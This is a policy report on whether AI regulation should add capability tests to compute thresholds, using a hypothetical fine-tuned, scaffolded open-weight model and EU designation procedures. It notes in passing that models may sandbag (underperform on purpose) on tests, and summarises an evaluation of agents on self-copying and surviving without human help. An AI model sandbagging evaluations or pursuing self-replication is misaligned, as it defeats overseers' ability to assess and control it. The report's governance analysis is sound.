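# Capability tests as a second trigger for regulating fine-tuned and scaffolded AI models

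## Why training compute is the usual test, and the argument for a second one

Most laws on advanced AI use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models they apply to. They put extra duties on developers whose models exceed a fixed threshold. The threshold is easy to apply, but it doesn't measure what the model can do. A model that starts below it can become more capable with little additional training compute, through further training or through software that people build around it. Some researchers and lawmakers have therefore proposed a second test, which would cover models based on their capabilities.

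In this report, designation is the legal act or rule that brings a model under extra duties. A compute threshold is the number of training operations above which the law presumes that a model is covered. A capability trigger covers a model because of its test results. A backstop is a second trigger, used alongside the compute threshold, to cover models that the threshold misses.

### The two lines, 10^25 and 10^26

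Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as the multiplication of two decimal numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) compares the total to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's speed, in FLOP per second, is a separate quantity. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the fullest defence of the approach, gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations a second and performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 chips a week, and 10^26 would take ten times as many. Real training runs need more because chips seldom reach their rated speed. Heim and Koessler estimate the rental cost at roughly $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, using a price per chip-hour that they call optimistic and excluding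 salaries and failed runs.

The European Union uses the lower figure. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which makes it a systemic-risk model. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, according to Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

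The usual training-compute threshold in American measures is 10^26 operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed reporting duties at that level. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but California, New York and Illinois all use the same figure to define a "frontier model", as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* sets out. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. In California, every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state regular risk summaries. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial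 Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) gives the maximum penalty for these larger firms as $1 million per violation. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit.

### A model that stays under both

Suppose a company (the base developer) trains a model using 6 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes its parameters, also called weights, which are the learned numbers that determine how it responds to any input. The model is now an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download, run and change it.

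A team of five downloads the model and fine-tunes it, training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of worked solutions to machine-learning engineering problems. Heim and Koessler report that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the original compute, though they know of a case near 14%. At 1%, the team uses 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which costs about $42,000 at the prices above. The result is a derivative, a model made by changing an existing model's weights, and the team is its modifier.

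Then they put the derivative inside an agent program. The program gives the model a command line and a file for notes, lets it retry failed steps, and starts more copies of it to work on parts of the job. This kind of program is called a scaffold (benchmark reports often call it a harness). It changes no weights and adds no training FLOP, but it can greatly improve the model's performance. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), the best scaffold raised the small model GPT-5.4-mini's score from 0.488 to 0.855 on the paper's tests.

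The finished agent's training compute is 6.06 × 10^24 FLOP, including the fine-tuning. EU law counts fine-tuning toward the total if it happens before deployment (Recital 111, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). In Europe the team would not normally become the provider of a new model, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* reserves that status for modifications that use more than a third of the original training compute. Here that threshold is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 33 times what the team used. So neither the base developer nor the modifier has systemic-risk duties, and unless the Commission makes a separate decision, nobody is obliged to find out what the agent can do.

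### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, base their case for using training compute on its indirect relationship to risk. More compute goes with lower loss (the error in a model's predictions), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. The relationship between compute and loss has the best evidence, in the empirical regularities known as scaling laws. None of these relationships is tight, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

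Training compute is the usual test mostly for practical reasons. A developer can calculate it easily, and can estimate it before training from the model's design and the amount of data, so that security is in place during the run. A company that cuts compute to stay below the threshold also gets a weaker model, at least with the same algorithms, whereas it could deliberately lower a benchmark score and give up very little. Cloud providers can confirm how much compute a customer used without inspecting the model. And because compute costs money, a high threshold excludes start-ups and universities.

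Heim and Koessler therefore argue that a crude measure should trigger light, revocable duties, such as notification and closer scrutiny, while a more accurate measure can trigger heavier ones. Under their approach, compute determines which models deserve scrutiny, and capability tests then determine which of those models need safeguards and how strong the safeguards should be. They reject tests as the first filter because testers cannot easily prove that a capability is absent, and small changes in a prompt's wording can shift results. Developers can also choose tests that make their models look good, and a developer or even a model may underperform on purpose (sandbagging). Finally, no one can test a model before it exists, and regulators may lack the staff to check companies' results.

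These are good reasons against putting every model through capability tests. They are weaker reasons against using the tests as a backstop, which would keep the compute filter and add a way to regulate models that it misses. Heim and Koessler themselves mention pairing compute with capability evaluations, "to ensure catching the most capable models", as an option that becomes more relevant if scaling laws weaken.

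Their preferred order leaves a gap, because if only models above the compute threshold take the capability test, the derivative in the example is never tested. They recognize the problem and cite estimates that improvements after pre-training, the large initial run, can match the gain from using 5 to 20 times as much training compute. They still advise against counting fine-tuning compute, because scaling laws describe only the initial run and re-measuring every fine-tuned version would be impractical. Instead, they suggest that regulators set the compute threshold with enhanced systems in mind, perhaps with a tenfold safety margin.

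A model trained on 6 × 10^24 FLOP and improved by a factor of 5 to 20 would perform like one trained on 3 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. That whole range is above the European line of 10^25, and its top is above the American line. The calculation probably overstates the gain available to the five-person team, since the base developer will have achieved part of it before release. Lowering the European line tenfold to 10^24 FLOP, as a margin, would catch the model anyway. But it would also cover every other developer above that level, most of them harmless, and so lose the advantage that made compute attractive.

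Heim and Koessler also expect such improvements to make all models more capable, perhaps large ones more than small ones, so a model trained with little compute is unlikely to get several generations ahead of its peers. They may well be right about how models rank, but this is less reassuring when a danger begins at a fixed level of skill, because a derivative made with little compute can reach that level a year or two after the largest models did and still rank far below them.

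### Hooker's objection

The best-known criticism of compute thresholds came the same summer, when Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) called them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, which builds language models and so has a stake in where such thresholds are set.

Hooker's main evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily scores among those with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. The 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Much of this is explained by better data, better training methods, and techniques that use compute while a model is answering, which training FLOP counts don't include. Hooker also points out that a FLOP count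 covers a single model, while products often chain several models together or give one model tools. She notes that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number.

The leaderboard figures compare models from different years, and they show most clearly that a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. Heim and Koessler accept this and want regulators to revise the threshold. They complain that Hooker's essay "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for, and they have a point, since a filter used only to decide where to look can be rough. Hooker's remark about systems is harder for them to answer, because the agent in the example is a derivative model plus a scaffold, and no revision of a training-compute threshold will account for the scaffold.

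One of her complaints is out of date. In 2024 she could say that no deployed model met the American threshold, but by July 2026 a handful did, according to Mondaq. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP and 165 above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Too many models above the threshold now looks like a likelier problem than too few. That matters for a backstop too, since a second test would add to the number of models to regulate.

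Hooker proposes a threshold that moves each year with the distribution of new models, together with a risk index built from several measures. A capability trigger would fit into such an index. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy summary published by her employer, Cohere, divides the objection to compute thresholds into two claims: compute does not determine capability, and capability does not determine risk. The first claim supports testing, but the second also counts against a capability trigger, because a test score contains no information about who will use the model or for what.

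Later writers mostly want to keep the training-compute threshold and add something to it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) calls thresholds necessary but insufficient, and finds that none of the regimes he surveys imposes duties based on compute used after training. He cites four ways to reach high capability while staying below a threshold, taken from *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025): fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of compute when the model runs. The five-person team used the first method, and its retries and extra copies were close to the fourth.

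### The argument for a backstop

Dropping the compute threshold and testing every model would close the gap, but *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay in Transformer, argues that this would require thousands of expensive evaluations of models that nobody has reason to fear, which many start-ups could not afford. Some versions of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered both models above a compute threshold and models with similar capabilities. The essay calls this compromise "a bit of a fudge" but defends it. A capability-test backstop is a more detailed version of the same compromise, and it depends on five premises.

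1. Models below the compute threshold can gain dangerous skill cheaply. The last word matters: a modifier who had to spend 10^25 FLOP would run into the existing European line.
2. Testers can measure the dangerous skills, and lawmakers can draw a line on the resulting scale. The skills at issue here are autonomy, meaning long stretches of work without human help, and the ability to do AI research.
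3. Someone can identify the changed model or system as a thing to test. For the five-person team that might be the new weights, or the weights together with the agent program, and it is unclear whether next week's small update would make another.
4. Someone can test it well enough at bearable cost. Heim and Koessler's worry about missed capabilities belongs here, and so does the worry about start-ups.
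5. Regulators can apply the resulting designation fairly. Lawyers speak of legal certainty, the principle that people must be able to know in advance what the law requires of them. Compute does well by this standard: the team could have worked out its 6.06 × 10^24 FLOP on paper before buying an hour of chip time. It could not have worked out a test score.

Premise 1 is the reason to want a backstop, and the other four concern whether one could work. A backstop for all models needs all five. If the premises hold for some models but not others, the argument would support a narrower rule. This could happen because a company that runs a derivative on its own servers is much easier to find and test than several thousand people with a downloaded file. Premises 2 and 4 are also hard to satisfy together, because a test accurate enough to carry legal weight is likely to be expensive.

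The next section examines premise 1. The report then describes how European and American law already designates models by capability. Later sections examine premise 2 (what to measure and where to draw the line), premise 3 (what counts as new), premise 4 (first the work of finding a model's best performance, then who would test open-weight derivatives) and premise 5 (fair notice).

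## How much fine-tuning and scaffolding add

Premise 1 is that models below the compute threshold can gain dangerous skill cheaply. Whether the five-person team's fine-tuning and agent program are worrying depends on how much skill each kind of change adds, which several researchers have tried to estimate.

### Four routes past the count

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos) examines how each of the four methods listed earlier can keep a capable model under the threshold.

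Fine-tuning escapes compute thresholds mostly because it uses little compute. European law adds that compute to the model's total, but an extra 1% rarely pushes a model over the threshold. American rules were looser. Biden's executive order didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted, and SB 1047 would have counted it only for models already above the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They would exclude the rest because there is so much of it. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama.

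The 15% figure is calculated from the Chinchilla study, which measured how loss falls as training grows. Random variation in the study's loss data is around 1%, so a drop has to reach about 2% before anyone can be confident that it is real. Under the study's scaling law, producing that drop requires 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, times the original compute. Fine-tuning with less than 14.4% of the original compute would therefore make no detectable difference to general capability. But this assumes that fine-tuning continues the same training on the same sort of text. The five-person team trains on solutions to machine-learning problems, which could make the model much better at those problems while barely changing its general loss. Pistillo and Villalobos allow for exceptions, and cite a technique that greatly improved test performance with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

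Reusing an old model saves compute because a new model can learn from it. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". Kickstarting and reincarnation are similar methods for systems that learn by trial and reward. The compute count includes the student's training but not the teacher's, although the teacher largely determines what the student can learn. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, made this point in a joint post with writers from Google DeepMind. They cite DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute.

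Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse saves up to tenfold in compute, but part of that figure is based on how much smaller the student models are, not on how much compute they save. When they plot performance against compute directly, the best distilled models need 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. Distillation is still attractive to anyone short of chips, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists training on a stronger model's output among the three main ways for such labs to stay competitive. A company could also train a teacher model above the threshold, keep it in-house and sell only the student.

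Model expansion adds untrained parameters to a trained model and then trains the larger model, which learns faster than it would from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos report that this saves 20% to 76% of training compute. An expanded model that used 6 × 10^24 FLOP in total could match an ordinary one that used between 7.5 × 10^24 and 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. European law probably counts both rounds of training, so expansion lowers the counted total only by the amount of compute it saves. Training an enlarged model is also a large project, which suits a company near the compute threshold better than a small team with a downloaded model.

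Heavy use of inference compute is the cleanest way around a training-compute threshold because, as Ansari points out, it adds no training operations. Inference means running a trained model, and a user can put more compute into it by letting the model reason for longer, or by collecting many attempts and keeping the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can improve performance as much as about 100 times the training compute. The gains then level off, except in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times the inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times the training compute. Coding suits the method because a system can run each candidate program and discard the failures. Taken at face value, the estimate for ordinary tasks means that the example's model, at 6 × 10^24 FLOP, could perform like one trained with 6 × 10^26.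 Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that the law treat a threshold as crossed when extra inference compute is worth that much training.

The drawback is that the extra compute must be paid for on every request. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, derive a pattern already seen in experiments, that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so each equal gain in accuracy multiplies the compute required. They add that simple methods, such as taking the most common of many answers, have often gained too little to justify the expense, though better models are changing that. A company with millions of users therefore has good reason not to run its model this way, but someone who wants one harmful task done has to pay only once.

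### Compute-equivalent gain

Eight points on a mathematics test can't be directly compared with eight points on a general-knowledge quiz, so Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted score improvements into training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p, and the same model with some enhancement scores p\*. If an unenhanced model would need compute C′ to score p\*, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement improved the score as much as training with five times the compute would.

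One of their conversions concerns a verifier, a model that rates candidate solutions to mathematics problems so that the system can submit the best one. Researchers had usually trained verifiers on whether the final answer was right, and training one on whether each step was right raised the score by about 8 points. With the older kind of verifier, a model with roughly 200 times the initial training compute scored 72%, 20 points above the smaller model's 52%. If every point requires the same multiple of compute, an 8-point gain is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the compute. Fine-tuning the new verifier took about 0.001% of the original compute, but it also took 800,000 human judgements about individual steps, which a FLOP count doesn't include.

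Davidson and colleagues examined fourteen enhancements. Most of the gains they could estimate were above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the original training compute. A team of six fine-tuned Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model, on explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it roughly matched ChatGPT across a range of tests. The fine-tuning used 2.5% extra compute and produced a gain of about 10.

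In another case, a scaffold helped a model below what is now the EU threshold of 10^25 training FLOP beat one above it. LATS is a scaffold that lets a model write code, test it, reflect on its failures and search among alternatives. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 without the scaffold on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using about 80 times the usual inference compute. Common estimates put training compute at 2 × 10^24 FLOP for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. GPT-4 would presumably have gained from the scaffold as well.

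Davidson and colleagues admit that their individual figures are unreliable. They ran no experiments of their own and relied on published results, and the researchers who published them may have picked tests that favored their own methods. A high gain can also mean that extra training barely helps on that test. When they fitted curves to the results of Minerva, a fine-tuned mathematics model, one of the gains came out at 1,200,000, and they consider some of these numbers implausible. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* measured compute-equivalent gains by experiment, on a scaled-down GPT-2, but it studied improvements to the initial training run.

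The measure also doesn't work for agents, which is a more awkward limitation for a backstop. A bare language model can't execute code or keep files, so no amount of training would let it finish the long engineering jobs that the five-person team built its agent to do, and C′ doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues give no figure for many scaffolds for this reason.

### What further training has bought recently

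The Chinese company DeepSeek made R1-Zero, an open-weight model, by training an existing model with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers to practice problems. According to Epoch AI, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 training steps. The extra training used one-fifth as much compute as the base model's initial run.

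If the five-person team did the same to its model, it would use 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's prices, that would cost about $840,000, twenty times what the team spent, but a modest start-up could afford it. The addition would be below the European Commission's one-third mark for modifiers. Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% rule would count the extra training, but the total would be 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, still under the European threshold.

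OpenAI may have achieved something similar with less compute. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1 is GPT-4o with added reasoning training, which probably took under 10% of the compute used for GPT-4o's initial training. o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, up from 48% for GPT-4o. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, it scored 95%, up from 50%. Some of the improvement came from letting the model think for longer at run time. Epoch AI thinks that using the same compute for more initial training would have made almost no difference.

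Both cases probably overstate what a modifier could gain. They started from models without reasoning training, where the gains were easiest. Developers have since spent far more on that training (Epoch AI puts the growth at about tenfold every three to five months), so much of the easy improvement has probably already been made in recent open-weight models. DeepSeek and OpenAI also had large expert staffs. The tests are mathematics and science questions with definite answers, so they are a poor guide to long autonomous work or to AI research, where much of the difficulty is choosing what to try.

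### Scaffolds around unchanged models

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid in at most two guesses. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that one independent researcher built around commercial models over several months. The system collects up to 29 candidate solutions to each puzzle. Some come from a text version of the grids, some from a picture, and some from programs the model writes to transform the grids. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the candidates with their reasoning and choose two answers.

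The system scored 72.9% on puzzles that the benchmark's organisers keep hidden, compared with 52.9% for GPT-5.2 alone at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-5.2 is the fairest baseline because it generated 21 of the 29 candidates and did all the judging, though Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 generated the rest. The system cost $38.99 a puzzle, about twenty times the $1.90 for GPT-5.2 alone. Land had tuned the system on public puzzles, where it scored 76.1%, so most of the performance carried over to the hidden set. It also scored 94.5% on the older and easier ARC-AGI-1, which Land hadn't used during design. Land expects the advantage to shrink as single models improve, and reports that newer releases had already narrowed it at a fraction of the price.

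GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, gained more from a simpler change. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) explains that ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, in the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9%, at a cost of $19,000, in the Provider Adapter, which preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

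The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none". That is 34 points higher than its score in the Standard harness with reasoning at maximum. On runs solved in both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

The 37-point difference could be attributed to the scaffold or to the standard test, which discards reasoning the model relies on. Either way, the score depended heavily on software outside the model. The better software was also cheaper to run and used less inference compute, which is a problem for Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal to count heavy inference compute.

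Regulators wouldn't need a backstop to find either of these systems, because Astra is a flagship from one of the richest developers and Land's system runs on three other companies' best models. The GPT-5.4-mini result in *AI4AI at Test-Time* is more relevant, since that model is small.

### Narrow gains and general ones

Many enhancements improve only some abilities. Toolformer, a small model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had about twenty times its training compute. Its translation did not improve significantly, even though one of its tools was a translation system. InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, had a compute-equivalent gain above 3,900 when human judges rated how well it followed them, but no gain on many standard language tests. Davidson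 and colleagues also found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting when they used data from newer models.

According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the general view is that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has. R1-Zero fits this view fairly well, since its very large improvement took 20% of the original compute, well above the 1% that is typical of fine-tuning. Davidson and colleagues note that larger models often benefit more from enhancements, and that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools at all. Epoch AI has doubts about compute thresholds but still expects frontier capabilities to appear where developers use the most compute.

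This is good evidence that a cheap derivative won't become a frontier model across the board. It is less reassuring about particular skills, because a dangerous skill can be narrow. Davidson and colleagues mention an agent that used GPT-4 to plan chemical experiments and carry them out with laboratory robots, which didn't require it to be better at translation. Much of AI research is programming, and a program can check whether code runs or whether a trained model's score went up. AI research is therefore more like the mathematics and coding tasks, where extra attempts help most, than like translation. Autonomy may also be cheap to improve, because a scaffold can partly supply planning, memory and recovery from errors.

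### Beating the base model and reaching a dangerous level

Nearly all of these results compare an enhanced model with an unenhanced one. Premise 1 requires a comparison with a fixed level of skill, because a derivative can improve enormously and remain harmless. Davidson and colleagues describe an early example, in which Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents on tasks related to copying themselves and surviving without human help. Scaffolds let the agents do things that a bare model couldn't attempt, such as searching a file system for a password, but none of the agents managed the harder tasks, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet. Models have improved too much since 2023 for this result to show what present agents can do, but each model still has to be tested for whether it is good enough to be dangerous, not only for whether it has improved.

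Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. At that pace, a model enhanced by a compute-equivalent gain of 10 would reach a dangerous level roughly 15 to 40 months earlier than an unenhanced model with the same training compute. Tests on derivatives of that size would find nothing until enhanced models reach that level. Once new base models of the same size have the skill on release, regulators have to deal with the base models themselves. The estimate is crude, since it combines an efficiency trend for training with gains that are often narrow, but it suggests that a backstop is useful for a year or more for each size of model.

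Premise 1 is plausible for models that are already close to a dangerous level, and most plausible where software can check the work. Its strongest form remains unproven, because Davidson and colleagues, Pistillo and Villalobos, and Epoch AI do not document any derivative that reached dangerous autonomy or skill at AI research using around 1% of the original compute. The evidence justifies testing modified models whose base models come near a dangerous level, but not testing every modified model. The tests would also have to cover scaffolds, because Land's system added 20 points and the Astra adapter added 37 without changing any weights.

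## How the European Union and the United States designate models by capability

The European Union and the United States each already have a rule that covers AI models based on their capabilities. The EU's rule has been in the AI Act, alongside the compute threshold, since the Act entered into force in August 2024. President Trump created the US rule by executive order in June 2026. Either rule could in principle cover a model modified with very little compute, but neither fits the five-person team's derivative well.

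### The five parts of a capability trigger

A capability trigger needs five parts:

- the capability, which is the skill that lawmakers are worried about
- the test, which is the way of measuring that skill, including the tasks, the scaffold and who runs it
- the cut-off, which is the result at which the rule starts to apply, either a fixed score or a position relative to other models
- the decision-maker, who determines that a model has reached the cut-off, and who may be the developer
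- the legal effect, which can be anything from a duty to send a notice to a ban on release

Under a complete trigger, a government institute might run a model in a standard scaffold on a fixed set of week-long machine-learning projects. If the model finished at least half of them, the institute's director would designate it, and its developer would have to report serious incidents. Using a better scaffold or a cut-off of four-fifths would change which models the rule covers.

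A compute threshold is simpler than a capability trigger because it doesn't require testing what a model can do. The statute sets a cut-off in FLOPs, and developers can do the calculation themselves. A capability trigger can also become law with some of its parts undefined, as happened in the European Union.

### Two routes into the EU's stricter class

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, one of the two ways a general-purpose model can become a systemic-risk model is by having "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. A model with these capabilities qualifies without an official decision. According to Article 52 in the European Commission's consolidated text, the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission starts once a model meets this condition, or once it becomes known that it will.

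The 10^25 presumption belongs to this route, so the European compute threshold is legally a shortcut for proving a capability. A model trained with less compute is also a systemic-risk model if it has that capability. But Article 51 lists no benchmarks and sets no passing score, so a provider below the threshold can't easily tell whether its model qualifies. The European Commission's general FAQ even calls the route the "compute threshold condition".

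Capability evidence is more useful to a provider that wants to avoid the duties. A provider above 10^25 FLOP can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it notifies the provider. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider that doesn't comply while it waits risks being in breach.

The European Commission can also designate a model by deciding that it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of the first kind. In doing so, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, gives examples: the size or quality of the training data, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use.

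Point (e) of the annex, which covers benchmarks, autonomy and tools, is the important one for the dangers in premise 2. The European Commission writes in its FAQ on AI agents that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation, though it calls its thinking about agents preliminary. The recital's examples do not include skill at AI research, but a benchmark of that skill could presumably still count as evidence, because the Commission lists evaluations of a model's capabilities among the criteria in a separate document.

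The number of users does not measure capability, so the Commission could designate a mediocre model because half of Europe's businesses depend on it. It could also decline to designate a model with strong benchmark results because it has few users. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment", which lets the Commission judge unusual cases but makes the outcome hard to predict from any one test.

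### Equivalent to which models?

Recital 111 of the EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever a company releases a better flagship model. This makes sense for a law about frontier models but works badly as a backstop for derivatives, because a derivative that reached a dangerous level of skill a year or two after the flagships did would by then be too far behind them to count.

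The same recital also contains a much lower standard, describing designation as a way to reach models equivalent to "those captured by the set threshold". The threshold covers models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which by common estimates include GPT-4, released in 2023. The team's derivative has used 6.06 × 10^24 FLOP, so it would need a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.65 to perform like a model at the threshold. Most of the gains that Davidson and colleagues estimated are well above that.

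The choice between these readings largely determines whether the backstop can catch cheap derivatives. The team's model might well qualify under the lower standard, but under the higher one it would have to match the world's best models.

The higher standard has better support in the text. Article 51 ties designation to the high-impact capabilities of the first route, and the Commission's general FAQ also compares designated models with "the most advanced models". The guidelines behind that FAQ aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation, so the lower standard remains possible.

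Even a very skilled derivative may be too specialised to qualify. According to Recital 111, benchmarks used for designation should be strong predictors of a model's generality, whereas cheap fine-tuning mostly improves particular skills. If autonomy alone can decide a case, as the FAQ on agents suggests, a derivative that matched flagship models only at working unattended for long periods might still qualify. If it cannot, the Commission would have to explain why a model with ordinary abilities in most areas belongs in a class meant for the most capable.

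The Commission could settle much of this without a new Act. It can adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, to change the thresholds, add benchmarks and specify the criteria in Annex XIII. If it set a fixed score on a named test, the provider of a model below 10^25 FLOP could at least check whether the model reached that score. One benchmark formula is already before the Commission, and the next section examines it.

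### From an alert to a designation

Suppose the team publishes the derivative's weights under its own name for download in Europe, and outside researchers then report that the model, with its agent program, can carry out machine-learning projects for days without help.

They might take this to the scientific panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts that advises on the Act's enforcement. The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Under Article 90 in the European Commission's text, the panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel needs reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. At least a simple majority must support the alert, according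 to the panel's rules on EUR-Lex.

The alert must give the facts, the panel's reasons and a point of contact for the provider. A contact is easy to give for a large company, but a modifier who uploads weights under a pseudonym may not have one.

Article 52 mentions designation after an alert about a concrete risk but not after an alert that a model meets the conditions in Article 51, which is slightly odd because the second kind concerns classification. Under Recital 163 in the European Commission's text, both kinds should lead to follow-up. The omission probably makes little difference, because the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative, using what the panel has told it.

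After an alert, and after informing the board of member states' representatives, the Commission may use its supervisory powers to assess the matter, including the power to evaluate models under Article 92. But according to the text of that article on ai-act-law.eu, the AI Office can evaluate a model only to check whether a provider is complying with the Act, if the documents it has obtained are insufficient, or to investigate the risks of models "with systemic risk". The derivative isn't in that class yet, and the Commission would want to test it to find out whether it should be.

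The Commission could answer by pointing to Article 90, which lets it use these powers after an alert that a model may belong in the class. It could also call the evaluation a compliance check, since a provider whose model already has high-impact capabilities should have notified the Commission. Both arguments seem reasonable, but a provider that didn't want its model tested would have grounds to object.

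The objection would make little difference here because the Commission can download the open weights itself. It would need its legal powers mainly to get access to what the team had kept private, such as the agent program. A company that ran a derivative only on its own servers could resist much more effectively.

Where the power applies, it is broad. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets the Commission request access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to every level that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, which matter when a test involves thousands of attempts. It can also make the provider turn off logs that would show what the evaluators did.

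The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation on its behalf. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, so an expert could in principle vote for an alert and then run the evaluation that follows.

The regulation covers access and independence in detail, but its rules on evaluations don't specify what counts as a sufficient test. They name no benchmark, scaffold or amount of effort to spend on finding a model's best performance. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) makes a related complaint about the wider enforcement system, where the companies' own criteria still partly determine what "frontier" and "safe" mean. The Commission could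 use its own criteria when designating a model, but it would have to defend them.

With the results in hand, the Commission decides. It "may" designate the model, so even a clear result doesn't oblige it to act.

### Contesting the decision

A provider whose model crosses the compute threshold can include counter-arguments in its notification. Article 52 doesn't offer the same opportunity to a provider whose model the Commission designates under Annex XIII. That provider can ask for a reassessment, but no earlier than six months after the decision, and only with "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

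Suppose the evaluators had counted some failed projects as successes. Even if the team noticed the mistake on the day of the decision, the Commission could refuse to treat it as a new reason because it already existed when the Commission decided. The team would then have to rely on general EU law, which gives people a right to be heard before an authority takes an individual measure against them and lets them ask the EU courts to annul a decision. The July regulation guarantees at least 21 days to reply in writing to preliminary findings, but only in proceedings that may end in a fine.

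A moving cut-off also makes reassessment easier. If the most advanced models improve a great deal in six months, the team can cite that as a new reason, since its model no longer matches them. Under the higher standard, the Commission might then have to release the derivative from its duties, even though the model would be as capable and as dangerous as when it was designated.

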